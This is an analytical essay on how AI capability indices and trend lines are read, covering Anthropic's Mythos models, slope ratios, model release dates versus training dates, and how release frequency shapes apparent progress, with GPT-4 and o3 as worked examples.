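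Anthropic also pointed out that any AI help that went into building Mythos Preview came from earlier models, so the bend in the line couldn't count against Mythos Preview itself. That is true, but it also makes the measure less useful as a warning. If Mythos Preview did start to double the pace of research, the evidence would appear only when the models it helped to build were finished and tested. That would be later than Anthropic wants, since it intends its threshold to trigger early in a feedback loop.

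The most disputed argument is about productivity. Anthropic's technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI (the geometric mean of their answers). The company argued that this speeds up overall research by less than 2×, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. It estimated that doubling the pace of research would take a productivity gain of about 40×, roughly ten times what it had seen.

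Redwood Research, an AI safety group, doubted that the 4× productivity figure meant much, and in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* it asked how far the figure reflected Anthropic's own view. On one straightforward reading, the figure means Anthropic would be just as happy to lose its AI tools if each technical employee could instead do four hours' work in every hour, which would be an enormous effect. The survey was an opt-in Slack poll with 130 responses, and Anthropic warned against treating quick reactions as reliable.

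Even if we accept the 4×, the conclusion depends on how strongly progress responds to research labour. Suppose that progress rises as a fixed power of productivity:

progress multiplier = (productivity multiplier)^ε

Anthropic's estimate that it takes a 40-fold productivity gain to double progress implies an ε of about 0.19, so a fourfold gain speeds progress up by a factor of 1.3. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, estimated a factor of about 1.75 for the same fourfold gain. That implies an ε of about 0.40, so a 5.6-fold gain would be enough to double progress. The threshold for doubling was therefore far off on Anthropic's estimate but only a modest improvement away on Greenblatt's. No public evidence settles which value is right.

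Anthropic followed up early reports that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions by itself. The contributions were real, but they were smaller than people first thought, or of a different kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out a plan that came from a human. Anthropic noted that it had checked only the positive claims, so it wouldn't have found any contributions that people overlooked. An estimate of AI's total effect would need to include those as well.

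Together, these arguments make it unlikely that AI alone had doubled Anthropic's pace by April 2026. They don't put a tight limit on how much AI had contributed, and Anthropic said it was less confident in its conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

### What the next Claude models did

Whether Mythos Preview was a one-time jump or the start of a steeper trend depended on the models that followed. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 nine days later. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) reported that the new model beat Opus 4.6 and the then-current OpenAI and Google models on several key benchmarks, but not Mythos Preview. On the AECI, Anthropic fitted a line to its frontier up to Opus 4.6 and measured both new models against it:

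Opus 4.7: 1.0 / 13.6 × 12 = 0.9 months ahead

Mythos Preview: 5.8 / 13.6 × 12 = 5.1 months ahead

Opus 4.7 was within the normal scatter around the old trend. Because it scored lower than Mythos Preview, it didn't advance the frontier and had no effect on the slope ratio. The same was true of Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 1.4 points higher than Opus 4.7 after six weeks, when the old pace would have given a gain of 1.6. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8, that comparison rests on only 11 evaluations, down from 25 for previous launches.

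The later system cards give these scores:

| Model | Date (2026) | AECI | 95% interval | Earlier models in the same edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 28 May | 155.5 | not given | Opus 4.7 at 154.1, Mythos Preview at 158.3 |
| Mythos 5 | 9 June | 161.3 | 157.3 to 165.4 | Mythos Preview at 158.9 |
| Opus 5 | summer | 162.1 | 158.0 to 167.3 | Mythos 5 at 161.3 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | 162.0 | 158.2 to 169.0 | Mythos 5 at 159.5, Opus 5 at 160.7 |

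Anthropic refits the index for each card, so only scores within a row are safe to compare. Mythos 5's score, for instance, fell 1.8 points between June and September although the model had not changed. That drop equals about a month and a half of progress at the old pace.

Mythos 5 was the first real test of the steeper slopes. It came out 63 days after Mythos Preview, which had scored 158.9. Continuing at each of the slopes from April gives these forecasts:

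- old pace of 13.6 points a year: 161.3
- 28.8 points a year, from the breakpoint at Opus 4.5: 163.9
- 67.4 points a year, from the breakpoint at Opus 4.6: 170.5

Mythos 5 scored 161.3. Anthropic concluded that its models were still improving at the same rate as they had since Claude 3 Opus, and that Mythos Preview had shifted the trend line upwards without changing its slope. It considered this inconsistent with gains that compound from one model to the next. The score is strong evidence against a rate of 67.4 points a year, but much weaker evidence against a doubling, which would predict a score of 163.9, well inside the 95% interval for Mythos 5.

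Anthropic went further in the September card, calling the Mythos Preview jump "a one-time event" that had raised the whole trend line. Mythos 5.1 had gained 2.5 points on Mythos 5 in twelve weeks, compared with 3.1 at the old pace. The total gain from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.1 was 4.9 points in 147 days, or about 12 points a year. That looks like the old pace, but five months is a short time and the errors are large. If the errors for Mythos Preview and Mythos 5.1 are treated as independent, the 95% range for the slope is roughly −4 to 28 points a year. The real range should be narrower, because the two models took many of the same tests and their errors are probably related. Even so, these scores can't reliably distinguish an unchanged pace from a doubled one.

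Anthropic's other evidence was less reassuring. The same card repeated a finding from Anthropic's August risk report that there were early signs of potential acceleration, and noted that the company's internal indicators would be slow to pick up a recent change. METR tested Mythos 5.1 before its release and found that its performance on one research task was consistent with an above-trend gain in specific skills that matter for AI research. The task was a restricted version of a public contest to train a small language model quickly. However, METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had trained the models on similar tasks, and Mythos 5.1 still fell short of experts on work that needed judgment.

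The next model, Claude Mythos 5.2, made the September conclusion harder to defend. METR (2026) judged it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, relying mainly on the same training contest and on information from Anthropic. METR's November estimate that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled rested on much more internal evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, headed his section on the automated-research threshold "We Are Being Gaslit Here". The LessWrong user dprkay fitted a jump followed by a moderately faster trend to METR's graph, a pattern compatible with both the ordinary summer and the strong autumn. Anthropic may therefore have read its summer scores correctly, but the later doubling shows that two releases on the old pace can establish little about the trend.

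### When a lab launches a bigger model

Anthropic sells Claude in tiers that differ in size and price, and Mythos Preview belongs to a new tier above Opus. That could also explain the bend. A larger model usually scores higher than a smaller one built with the same methods, so a lab can rise above its own trend line by choosing to build and run a more expensive model.

Suppose a lab's methods improve every tier by 13.6 points a year, and its larger tier always scores 5.8 points more than its smaller one. When the lab launches the larger tier, the lab's best score rises by 5.8 points. With a breakpoint two months before the launch, the slope ratio is 3.6, the same as in the calculation for Mythos Preview, even though neither tier is improving faster than before.

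If this is what happened at Anthropic, each tier should have kept to the old slope, and at first each seemed to. Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 stayed on the old line, while the Mythos models ran roughly parallel above it. Mowshowitz drew this conclusion from Opus 4.7, which he found "almost exactly on the line". He attributed Mythos Preview's lead to its larger size, and added that Anthropic had probably evaluated it after a longer delay than other models.

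Anthropic put Claude Opus 5 at 162.1, level with Mythos 5 within the margin of error, and described it as the first Opus-class model above the old trend. It scored about six points more than Opus 4.8 after at most three months, when the old pace would have added no more than 3.6. This complicates the explanation that only a bigger model could get above the trend. Anthropic may have made Opus 5 larger than its predecessors, or trained it partly on outputs from a Mythos model, a common way of passing a large model's abilities to a smaller one. Anthropic's methods may also have improved faster than before. The company called the picture inconclusive.

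Opus 5 also showed a weakness in the rule for choosing models. Its score was nominally the highest Anthropic had measured, but Anthropic treated it as not advancing the frontier and left the slope ratios unchanged. By September, Anthropic was calling Opus 5 its previous frontier. When two models score less than a point apart and their intervals are nine points wide, deciding whether the newer one is a record takes judgment, and with so few models on the trend line, each decision can affect the slope.

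An analyst can reduce the problem by fitting a separate line to each tier, or by comparing models that cost about the same to run. But separate lines would have even fewer points than the single one, and labs rarely publish the size of their models. Tier names aren't a reliable substitute for size, because a lab can change what goes into a tier without changing the name. The single line is still valid for some purposes, since a bigger model really is more capable, but a gain that comes from size isn't evidence that the lab's researchers have sped up.

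### When a lab is catching up

A lab that was behind can break its own trend by closing the gap. A company that starts ten months behind the leaders and draws level in a year has covered 22 months of frontier progress in 12 months, which is 1.83 times the frontier's pace. If it was previously moving at the same pace as the frontier, its slope ratio is also 1.83, almost exactly the lower of Anthropic's two figures. Meta closed four months of its ten-month gap in the year to April 2026, which works out at about 1.3 by the same calculation.

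Catching up is often easier than leading, because a lab that is behind can read published research, hire people who know how the leading models work, or buy the chips it lacked. Its own research may also have become more productive, but comparing a release with the lab's earlier models can't separate that from catching up. The lab can't keep improving at the same rate once it has caught up, so a forecaster who extended its recent trend would wrongly expect it to pull well ahead of the other labs.

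Much of Mythos Preview's five-month lead over Anthropic's own trend may have come from catching up with other labs. Some estimates in spring 2026 put the model only about a month ahead of the trend across all labs, which fits that explanation. The cross-lab trend is therefore a useful check on a comparison with the lab's own earlier models. If a lab jumps ahead of its own trend while the frontier advances at its usual pace, the lab may well be catching up, unless it was already in front.

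### GPT-4 against GPT-3.5 and against the field

AI companies were making both comparisons well before Anthropic's index existed. In the GPT-4 technical report of March 2023, OpenAI printed a table that set GPT-4 beside GPT-3.5, its own previous model, and beside the best outside system on each benchmark. The outside systems included ones that their developers had tuned for that particular test. These are five of the rows, in percent except for DROP, a reading test with its own 100-point score:

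| Benchmark | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Best outside system | Lead over GPT-3.5 | Lead over outside system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 86.4 | 70.0 | 75.2 | 16.4 | 11.2 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 67.0 | 48.1 | 65.8 | 18.9 | 1.2 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 92.0 | 57.1 | 87.3 | 34.9 | 4.7 |
| HellaSwag (everyday reasoning) | 95.3 | 85.5 | 85.6 | 9.8 | 9.7 |
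| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 80.9 | 64.1 | 88.4 | 16.8 | −7.5 |

The choice of baseline matters a lot on some benchmarks and not at all on others. On HellaSwag, GPT-3.5 was already about as good as the best outside system, so GPT-4's lead over each is about the same. On MMLU, GPT-4's lead shrinks by about a third when the baseline changes from GPT-3.5 to Google's Flan-PaLM, but it is still large. On HumanEval, which tests programming, GPT-4 barely beats the best outside system, even though its lead over GPT-3.5 suggests that OpenAI had made a huge advance.

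The HumanEval row also shows that an "outside" system isn't always independent of the lab. The 65.8% score came from CodeT, a Microsoft method that generates tests and uses them to choose among many candidate programs. GPT-3.5 wrote those programs, so much of the record was due to OpenAI's own earlier model. OpenAI also listed the best outside language model given at most a few examples of each task and no special tuning. On HumanEval that was Google's PaLM, which scored 26.2%, nearly 41 points below GPT-4.

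## Dating a model by public release or by the end of training

The GPT-4 in OpenAI's table finished training in August 2022, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), but the public could not use it until 14 March 2023, about seven months later. An analyst can place GPT-4 on a chart at either date. The gap between them is longer than Claude Fable 5.2's lead over Epoch's cross-lab line, so the choice of date can easily decide whether a release is judged to have jumped ahead of trend.

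The main argument for the public release date is that anyone can check it. Labs announce the exact day, and every model on sale has a release date, so the same rule works for every company. Release is also when a model can start to affect people outside the lab. Outsiders usually test the version on sale, so the score and the release date belong to the same version.

A release date depends on a lab's decisions as well as its abilities. A lab may hold back a finished model while it runs safety tests or waits for enough chips to serve its customers, or it may rush a model out because a rival is about to launch. The end of training is more useful for judging whether AI research is speeding up, because it is closer to when the lab first had the capability. It is also closer to when the lab's own researchers could start using the model, which matters for the feedback loop that worries Anthropic.

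The end of training is much harder to date than the public release. Outsiders usually can't verify the date a lab gives, and the lab may not give one. The phrase can also refer to the end of either pretraining or post-training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents. In post-training, the lab fine-tunes it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and teaches reasoning models to work through hard problems. An analyst who uses the end of pretraining will date a reasoning model to before it learned to reason. A lab can also fine-tune one pretrained model several times and release the results months apart, and those releases would all share a date. The end of post-training avoids both problems, but it may fall only days before the release.

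Several other events come between the end of training and public release. Staff may use a model for weeks before anyone else knows about it. The lab may then give selected partners access, or announce test results before customers can buy the model. The date of first internal use is best for judging whether the model could have sped up the lab's own research. The model starts to have effects outside the company when partners get access. Forecasters care most about the announcement, because that is when they learn what the lab can do.

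### How a change of date changes the lead

Suppose a trend line has the value a + b × t at time t, where t is in years and b is the slope in points per year. A model with score S and date t is then this far ahead:

months ahead = 12 × (S − a − b × t) / b

Now date the same model D months earlier and leave the line alone. The line is b × D/12 points lower at the earlier date, so the model's distance above it grows by that amount. Converting the extra distance to months gives:

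12 × (b × D/12) / b = D

The model gains exactly D months. The slope cancels out, so the gain is the same for any score, whether the trend is fast or slow. This also holds for time horizons if the line is straight on a logarithmic scale.

If the analyst dates every model D months earlier, the whole line moves D months to the left. The model gains D months from its own new date and loses D months to the line, so its lead doesn't change. A delay affects the verdict only if it differs from the delays of the other models:

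change in lead = the model's delay − the usual delay of the models on the line

This is exact when the models on the line all have the same delay. It is a good approximation when their delays vary but don't tend to grow or shrink over time.

If a lab and its rivals all need six months to get from the end of training to release, switching to training dates leaves the lab's lead unchanged. If the rivals need only two months, its lead grows by four months. Using the training date for only that lab's model adds the full six months, which is right only if the rivals released their models the day they finished training them.

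### What OpenAI finished in August 2022

In one edition of the GPT-4 report, OpenAI wrote that it spent six months on "safety research, risk assessment, and iteration" before launch. Another edition has eight months in the same sentence. OpenAI's launch announcement, which the programmer Willison (2023) reproduced, also mentions six months, spent "iteratively aligning" the model. Six months before the 14 March launch was mid-September, and eight months before was mid-July, when the model was still training. According to a footnote in the six-month edition, some of the safety work, such as testing versions saved partway through training, began before those six months. The two figures therefore probably count different work and don't cast doubt on August as the end of training.

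The training that finished in August was almost certainly pretraining. Ryan Lowe, who co-led OpenAI's work on making models do what people want, told Fortune magazine that after pretraining, the company had spent about six months fine-tuning GPT-4 to make it safer and easier to use (Kahn, 2023). On a page about its technology, OpenAI also describes six months of "iterating on post-training" before the release.

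Some of the feedback used in that work came from ChatGPT users, according to Lowe. OpenAI also trained GPT-4 on ChatGPT answers that users had flagged as false. ChatGPT launched on 30 November 2022, so part of the training data for the released GPT-4 did not yet exist in August.

OpenAI post-trained GPT-4 in several stages. People wrote example answers for GPT-4 to imitate and ranked answers it had produced. OpenAI trained a second model to predict the rankings and used its predictions as a reward. A classifier built from GPT-4 gave an extra reward for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones. To reduce invented facts, OpenAI had GPT-4 list the errors in its own answers and rewrite them, then trained it on pairs of original and rewritten answers.

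How much of GPT-4's ability already existed in August 2022 depends on the test. OpenAI found that GPT-4's exam results came mainly from pretraining. On multiple-choice questions, the pretrained and fine-tuned models did equally well on average. The scores for MMLU, HumanEval and the other benchmarks in OpenAI's comparison with GPT-3.5 also came from the pretrained model. In *The Age of AI has Begun*, an essay reprinted by SHRM, Bill Gates recalls watching OpenAI's model correctly answer 59 of 60 multiple-choice questions from an advanced school biology exam in September 2022. The timing suggests that the model was an early version of GPT-4.

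On other tests, the later work mattered a great deal. OpenAI's measures against invented facts raised accuracy on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, from 30% for an earlier version to about 60%. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources, but it had only earlier versions. OpenAI noted that the final version could handle longer texts and was in some cases better at solving problems. August 2022 is therefore a reasonable date for GPT-4's exam knowledge but too early for its reliability as an assistant. Neither August 2022 nor the release date is the single correct choice for an index that combines many benchmarks.

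Members of the public also used GPT-4 before its official release, in February 2023, without knowing it. Fortune (2023) reported that Microsoft had confirmed that a preview of its Bing search engine had run on an early version of GPT-4 for the previous five weeks.

GPT-4 scored 126.2 in Epoch's September 2026 table, and Epoch's non-reasoning line starts at 123.0 on the day of GPT-4's release:

(126.2 − 123.0) / 6.4 × 12 = 6 months ahead

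The date-shift rule gives its lead at the other dates:

| Date given to GPT-4 | Months ahead |
|---|---|
| End of pretraining, August 2022 | 13 |
| First use in the Bing preview, early February 2023 | 7 |
| Public release, 14 March 2023 | 6 |

The 13 months are only an illustration. Epoch's line begins with GPT-4, so reaching August 2022 means extending it seven months back from its first point, and the frontier may have been moving at a different pace then. GPT-4 is also one of the ten models behind the line and pulls its early end upwards. A further problem is that the calculation moves GPT-4 and leaves its rivals at their release dates. The rivals' training dates are mostly unknown. If they took three months on average to reach the public, GPT-4's lead by training date would be:

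6 + 7 − 3 = 10 months

If they took seven months, as GPT-4 did, its lead would still be six. Getting 13 requires rivals that took no time at all.

OpenAI considered waiting even longer. It recruited forecasters to predict how the launch would affect the race between AI developers, and they expected a further six-month delay to slow the race. With that delay, GPT-4 would have come out in September 2023, and a chart based on release dates would have put it exactly on the same trend line. It would have been the same model and still the best available, since no rival beat it until early 2024. The chart also would not have shown that OpenAI had the model for more than a year before launching it.

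### From ChatGPT to GPT-4

For the public, GPT-4 followed ChatGPT by 104 days, or 3.4 months. Progress seemed extraordinarily fast to anyone who had tried both. But OpenAI had built ChatGPT from a model in its GPT-3.5 series that finished training in early 2022. If "early 2022" means about the middle of February, that model waited 9.5 months before ChatGPT appeared, even longer than GPT-4 waited for its own release. The gap between the two ends of training was therefore:

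3.4 + 9.5 − 7 = 5.9 months

The improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 took 5.9 months by training dates and 3.4 months by release dates, so release dates make OpenAI look about 1.7 times as fast. This ratio is imprecise because OpenAI gave only approximate dates for the end of training. If GPT-3.5 finished at the end of March and GPT-4 at the start of August, the gap was four months. If they finished at the start of January and the end of August, it was eight. Release dates could therefore make OpenAI look anywhere from 1.2 to 2.3 times as fast.

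Differences in the delay between the end of training and public release distort a rate of progress, calculated by dividing a gain by the time between two releases, more than they distort a comparison with a trend line. In a trend-line comparison, a difference of two and a half months adds two and a half months to a model's lead, whatever the period covered. The same difference can nearly double the calculated rate if the releases were close together, but would change it by about 7% over three years.

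### o3 in December and in April

OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025, 117 days later. Epoch AI records both dates, one as the model's publication and the other as its release. The September trend line uses the release. On that day o3 was 1.4 points above the line, and the date-shift rule gives its lead in December:

release date: 1.4 / 14.2 × 12 = 1.2 months ahead

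announcement date: 1.2 + 3.8 = 5.0 months ahead

With a five-month lead, o3 would have been further above the trend than any of the 13 models on Epoch's line. Its lead would have matched those that GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 appeared to have in November 2026, before adjusting for changes to the index. The other models' dates would offset little of this lead, because every record-setting model from GPT-5 onwards has the same date for publication and release. Refitting the line with o3 dated to December would reduce the lead somewhat, because it would raise the early part of the line.

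Using the earlier date would also change which model held the record. Epoch credits OpenAI's o1 with the second-longest lead in the index's history, a little over three months starting in December 2024. If o3 is dated from its announcement, o1's lead lasted less than three weeks.

Much of the argument about whether o3 was a leap took place in December and rested on one test, ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples. Models' scores had risen from 0% in 2020 to 5% in 2024. The version of o3 that OpenAI previewed that month scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. Willison (2024) quoted François Chollet, co-founder of the nonprofit behind the test, who called the result a "step-function increase in AI capabilities".

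In April OpenAI released a different model to the public. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reported that OpenAI had confirmed the difference, and gave scores for the new model. It solved 41% of the puzzles at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium, but returned too few answers at high for a reliable score. OpenAI told ARC Prize that the public model would use less computing power per answer than the preview had. OpenAI had also trained the preview on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset, but had not trained the April model directly on it. The April model could interpret images, which the preview could not, and OpenAI had tuned it for chat.

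Epoch's index uses the version of o3 released in April. Dating its score to December assumes that the preview would have done as well across dozens of benchmarks, which the ARC-AGI results can't establish. They do show that OpenAI had something far beyond its earlier models on at least one hard test four months before customers could use it. That was real news about the frontier for a forecaster in December, but the April date is safer for a later chart because the score and the date then describe the same model.

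### Mythos Preview without a public release

Claude Mythos Preview has no public release date because Anthropic gave it only to selected partners. Anthropic had never before published a system card for a model it didn't put on sale, so its earlier releases set no precedent for dating this one. Staff began using an early version on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review to check that the model wouldn't damage the company's own systems. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April.

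Anthropic first used Mythos Preview internally 42 days before announcing it, so plotting the model from its first internal use would add 1.4 months to its lead over any fixed line. That would be unfair if the other models stayed at their release dates, since staff presumably had early versions of those models too. The effect on Anthropic's slope ratio would be much larger. Claude Opus 4.6 came out on 5 February, 61 days before the announcement of Mythos Preview but only 19 days before its first internal use. Measuring the same gain over 19 days instead of 61 would raise the simplified slope ratio for the breakpoint at Opus 4.6 from 3.6 to about 11.

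*How good is Mythos?*, an essay from May, objects to the usual practice of placing Mythos Preview at 7 April on charts. Its own charts date Mythos Preview by its system card and every other model by general availability. The essay finds Mythos Preview one to two months ahead of the trend across all labs, but warns that this lead could result from the mismatched dates. It cites o3 as an earlier case where a lab published outstanding results months before release, and notes that selected companies very often get models weeks before the public.

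An analyst can remove the mismatch in two ways, which give different answers. One is to date every model by its first use outside the lab. Mythos Preview's date stays at 7 April, and the other models' dates move earlier by however long their partners had early access. If that was usually three weeks, Mythos Preview's lead over the trend shrinks by 0.7 months, but it is still slightly ahead.

The other way is to date a model by its general availability. Anthropic never made Mythos Preview generally available, but its successor's release date is a rough substitute. On 9 June, 63 days after Mythos Preview was announced, Anthropic released a more capable model for general use as Claude Fable 5. If the public got abilities like those of Mythos Preview on that day, the model's date moves 2.1 months later, which eliminates a lead of one or two months.

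Even 9 June is the release date for only some of those abilities. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same model in two configurations. Fable 5 has safeguards that block tasks in high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted, but only a small number of trusted partners can use it. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview mainly because of its cybersecurity skills, and the public still couldn't fully use those skills when Fable 5 launched.

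Dating by first outside use seems better here. Mythos Preview was finding security flaws in important software from April onwards, whether or not anyone could buy it. Counting only generally available models would also exclude from the trend the models that a lab considers too dangerous to sell, and a government that follows the frontier for security reasons would want to know about those first. The objection in *How good is Mythos?* still applies to any chart that uses the early date only for Mythos Preview.

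### Whether delays are getting shorter

The gap between announcing a leading model and releasing it has mostly disappeared. Epoch's table lists gaps of 117 days for o3 and 49 days for xAI's Grok-3 mini, both released in April 2025. The leading models that became generally available in the first half of 2026, including GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5, were each announced on the day they were released. Analysts will therefore seldom have to choose between the two dates, as they did with o3, unless labs restrict access to more models as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

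A lab can still announce and release a model on the same day after months of private testing, and Epoch's table has no column for the end of training that would show this delay. The table includes results for pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, so testing before launch continues. Mythos Preview was announced 42 days after its first internal use, but comparing that with GPT-4's seven months doesn't show that the delay has shortened. The seven months started at the end of pretraining, while the 42 days started when staff got a version that was ready to use.

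It is still possible to work out how much a change in delays would matter. A constant delay has no effect on the slope of the trend, even if nobody knows how long it is. If the delay changes steadily, then:

pace by release date = pace by training date × (1 − monthly change in delay)

Epoch's reasoning line rises 14.2 points a year and covers 21 months. Suppose that the usual delay shrank by three months over that period. The public would have been catching up with the labs, and the pace by training date would be lower:

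14.2 / (1 + 3/21) = 12.4 points a year

If the delay had grown by three months instead, the labs would have been moving faster than the public could see:

14.2 / (1 − 3/21) = 16.6 points a year

Either error would matter to a forecaster, but neither is nearly large enough to explain why reasoning models have improved by 14.2 points a year and non-reasoning models by only 6.4. To account for the whole difference, the delay between the end of training and release would have had to shrink by about 25 months over those 21 months. That would mean OpenAI finished training o1-mini in the summer of 2022, at about the time it finished pretraining GPT-4, and then waited two years to release it.

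## How infrequent releases make steady progress look like steps

Even if every model on a chart has the right date, the chart shows progress only on the days when a lab releases something. A lab's methods may improve every week, but its customers see nothing for months and then get all the improvement at once. The longer the gap between releases, the bigger the step looks, even if progress hasn't sped up.

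### How high a step should be

Suppose capability grows steadily at r points a year and a lab releases a model every g years. If each model is the best the lab can make that day, it beats the previous one by:

step = r × g

Epoch's cross-lab frontier has recently risen by roughly 14 points a year. A lab improving at that pace makes steps of 14 points if it releases once a year, and 2.3 points if it releases every two months.

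Steps at the frontier are smaller when several labs compete. If five equally good labs each release twice a year, evenly staggered, a new model comes out every tenth of a year and the best score so far rises 1.4 points at a time. Each model is still seven points better than the same lab's previous one. The same release therefore looks five times as large a step when the baseline is the lab's own previous model rather than the best model from any lab, even though every lab is improving at the same steady pace.

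Real labs aren't equally good. A lab three months behind the leader can't take the record until at least three months after the leader's last release. If every rival is more than six months behind a leader that releases twice a year, only the leader sets records, and the frontier again moves in seven-point steps.

Releases aren't evenly spaced either. If ten a year came at random times, the average step would still be 1.4 points, but the largest of ten steps would average:

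1.4 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10) = 4.1 points

So a year of perfectly steady progress would usually include one step about three times the normal size, and people would probably assume the lab behind it had discovered something.

The formula fits the real frontier well on average, but it is a poor guide to how large any one step should have been. The 13 reasoning models in Epoch AI's September 2026 table set records an average of 53 days apart. For that interval the formula predicts steps of 2.1 points, and the actual average was 2.2. But Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 2.0 points after the longest wait, 104 days, while o3 gained 2.4 points 16 days later. If each score has an error of about 1.5 points, the difference between two scores has an error of about 2.1 points, as large as the average step.

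### Leaps that mostly measure the wait

The wait between releases also distorts any comparison with the previous model. If both models are equally far above trend, the new one still beats the old one by as much as the trend rose between their releases. Only a larger gain is evidence of a jump.

A long wait between releases can by itself produce a large jump, as OpenAI's numbered models show. Epoch AI found that GPT-4's time horizon was 36 times GPT-3's. That is 5.2 doublings in the 33.5 months between the two releases, or one every 6.5 months. GPT-5's horizon was about 26 times GPT-4's after 28.8 months, or one doubling every 6.1 months. Both rates are close to METR's seven-month doubling time for 2019 to 2025.

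Few people experienced the second leap, from GPT-4 to GPT-5, as a leap because OpenAI released other models in between. In the METR figures reproduced in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, GPT-4 Turbo's time horizon was 1.6 times GPT-4's. The next releases multiplied it by 2.6 (o1-preview), 1.8 (o1), 2.3 (o3) and 1.5 (GPT-5). Together, these five modest steps make up the same 26-fold gain.

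More frequent releases make each step smaller even when the rate of progress stays the same, so smaller steps are easy to mistake for slower progress. *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (2025), an article from the day GPT-5 came out, described a "downshift in the pace of innovation from giant leaps to incremental gains", but also said that competition had pushed AI companies to release smaller upgrades more often. The doubling times show no sign of a slowdown.

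GPT-4's gain over GPT-3.5 is harder to judge. In December 2025 Epoch AI put GPT-3.5, which it dated to March 2022, at 118.6 and GPT-4 at 125.8, a gain of 7.2 points in a year. The fitted trend for the period was 8.3 points a year, so by this comparison GPT-4 made no more than a normal year's progress. But GPT-3.5 may itself have been well ahead of trend, since it scored almost nine points more than the model that held the record less than seven weeks earlier. If so, GPT-4 could be far above trend even though its gain over GPT-3.5 was ordinary.

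### GPT-4's year in the lead

Epoch AI found that GPT-4 had the highest score on its index for 352 days, from 14 March 2023 until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on 29 February 2024. OpenAI's o1 led for 98 days, the longest of any later model in the analysis, which ran to June 2026.

When the change came, it was tiny. GPT-4 scored 126.2 and Claude 3 Opus 126.5. GPT-4 had been 3.2 points, or six months, above the non-reasoning line at release. But the line had been rising all year, and Claude 3 Opus was 2.7 points below it:

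2.7 / 6.4 × 12 = 5 months behind

On a chart of the running best, AI appears to stall in 2023 and take off in 2024. Capability may have kept rising inside the labs without a new public model to show it. The Decoder suggests instead that GPT-4 was a genuine outlier and that rivals needed that long to match it. It adds that competition has since become fiercer, making leads shorter and steps smaller.

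The scores support a real lead over rivals. Epoch AI's table includes more than 50 other models released during GPT-4's year at the top, and none beat it, so the flat stretch doesn't come from a shortage of measurements. The best model from another company was Anthropic's Claude Instant, at 121.1. The lead was even longer if counted from August 2022, when OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4.

Rivals were also improving. Anthropic went from 119.5 with Claude 2 in July 2023 to 126.5 with Claude 3 Opus less than eight months later, a pace of about 11 points a year. None of that progress appears in the running best until the day Claude 3 Opus was released, because Anthropic's models had scored below the record until then.

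It is less clear what OpenAI could do by then. Its updates to GPT-4 scored no higher than the original until April 2024, but it may have had better models that it didn't release. If so, progress continued inside the labs while the public frontier stayed flat, and the first explanation is partly right too.

The trend line gives a rough idea of how much of GPT-4's year in the lead was due to its score being above trend. The line reached GPT-4's score of 126.2 in mid-September 2023, so GPT-4 would have led for six months even if labs had released models exactly on trend every day. For the other five and a half months, no lab released a model that reached the trend.

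These figures are imprecise. GPT-4's 90% interval runs from 120.8 to 130.1, which would put it anywhere from four months behind the line to 13 months ahead. Epoch also counts a model as the new leader however small its margin. If a new leader had to win by a full point, GPT-4's lead would last 392 days, until GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024.

### Four ways to prepare the same scores

More frequent releases can make it look as though AI progress has sped up. Under steady progress, the best score so far meets the trend line on each release day and falls behind it until the next release, so on average it is half a step below the line. At 14 points a year, that average gap is 7 points with yearly releases but only 1.2 with releases every two months. If labs switch from the first schedule to the second, the average gap shrinks by 5.8 points, which an analyst could mistake for faster progress.

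Epoch's April 2026 study of whether AI had accelerated had to rule this out, because labs had been releasing models more and more often. Epoch AI prepared the scores in four ways:

| Preparation | What the analyst fits | Distortion it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Record-setting releases | One point for each model that beat all earlier ones | Weaker models pull the line down |
| Named releases | The main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Minor variants and lucky scores decide which models count |
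| Daily best | The running best, with one point per day | Busy months count for more than quiet ones |
| Daily interpolated | A straight line from each record to the next, with one point per day | More frequent releases look like faster progress |

The two daily methods differ most clearly before GPT-4. In mid-September 2022, the running best was still GPT-3.5's 118.6. Interpolation assumes that capability rose steadily between releases, so it puts the frontier at 122.2, halfway to GPT-4's score. The methods give almost the same results for the year after GPT-4's release, because GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus have nearly the same score and the line between them is almost flat.

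Interpolation requires the next record, so a forecaster judging a model on its release day can't use it for the latest part of the frontier.

Epoch then fitted eight kinds of curve to each version of the data, from a straight line to a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three of its four measures (the ECI, the time horizon and an index of mathematics tests). The best fit used separate lines for reasoning models and other models, with a one-off jump for reasoning models and a slope two to three times as steep. The broad conclusions were the same for all four versions of the data, so the acceleration of 2024 isn't just an effect of more frequent releases.

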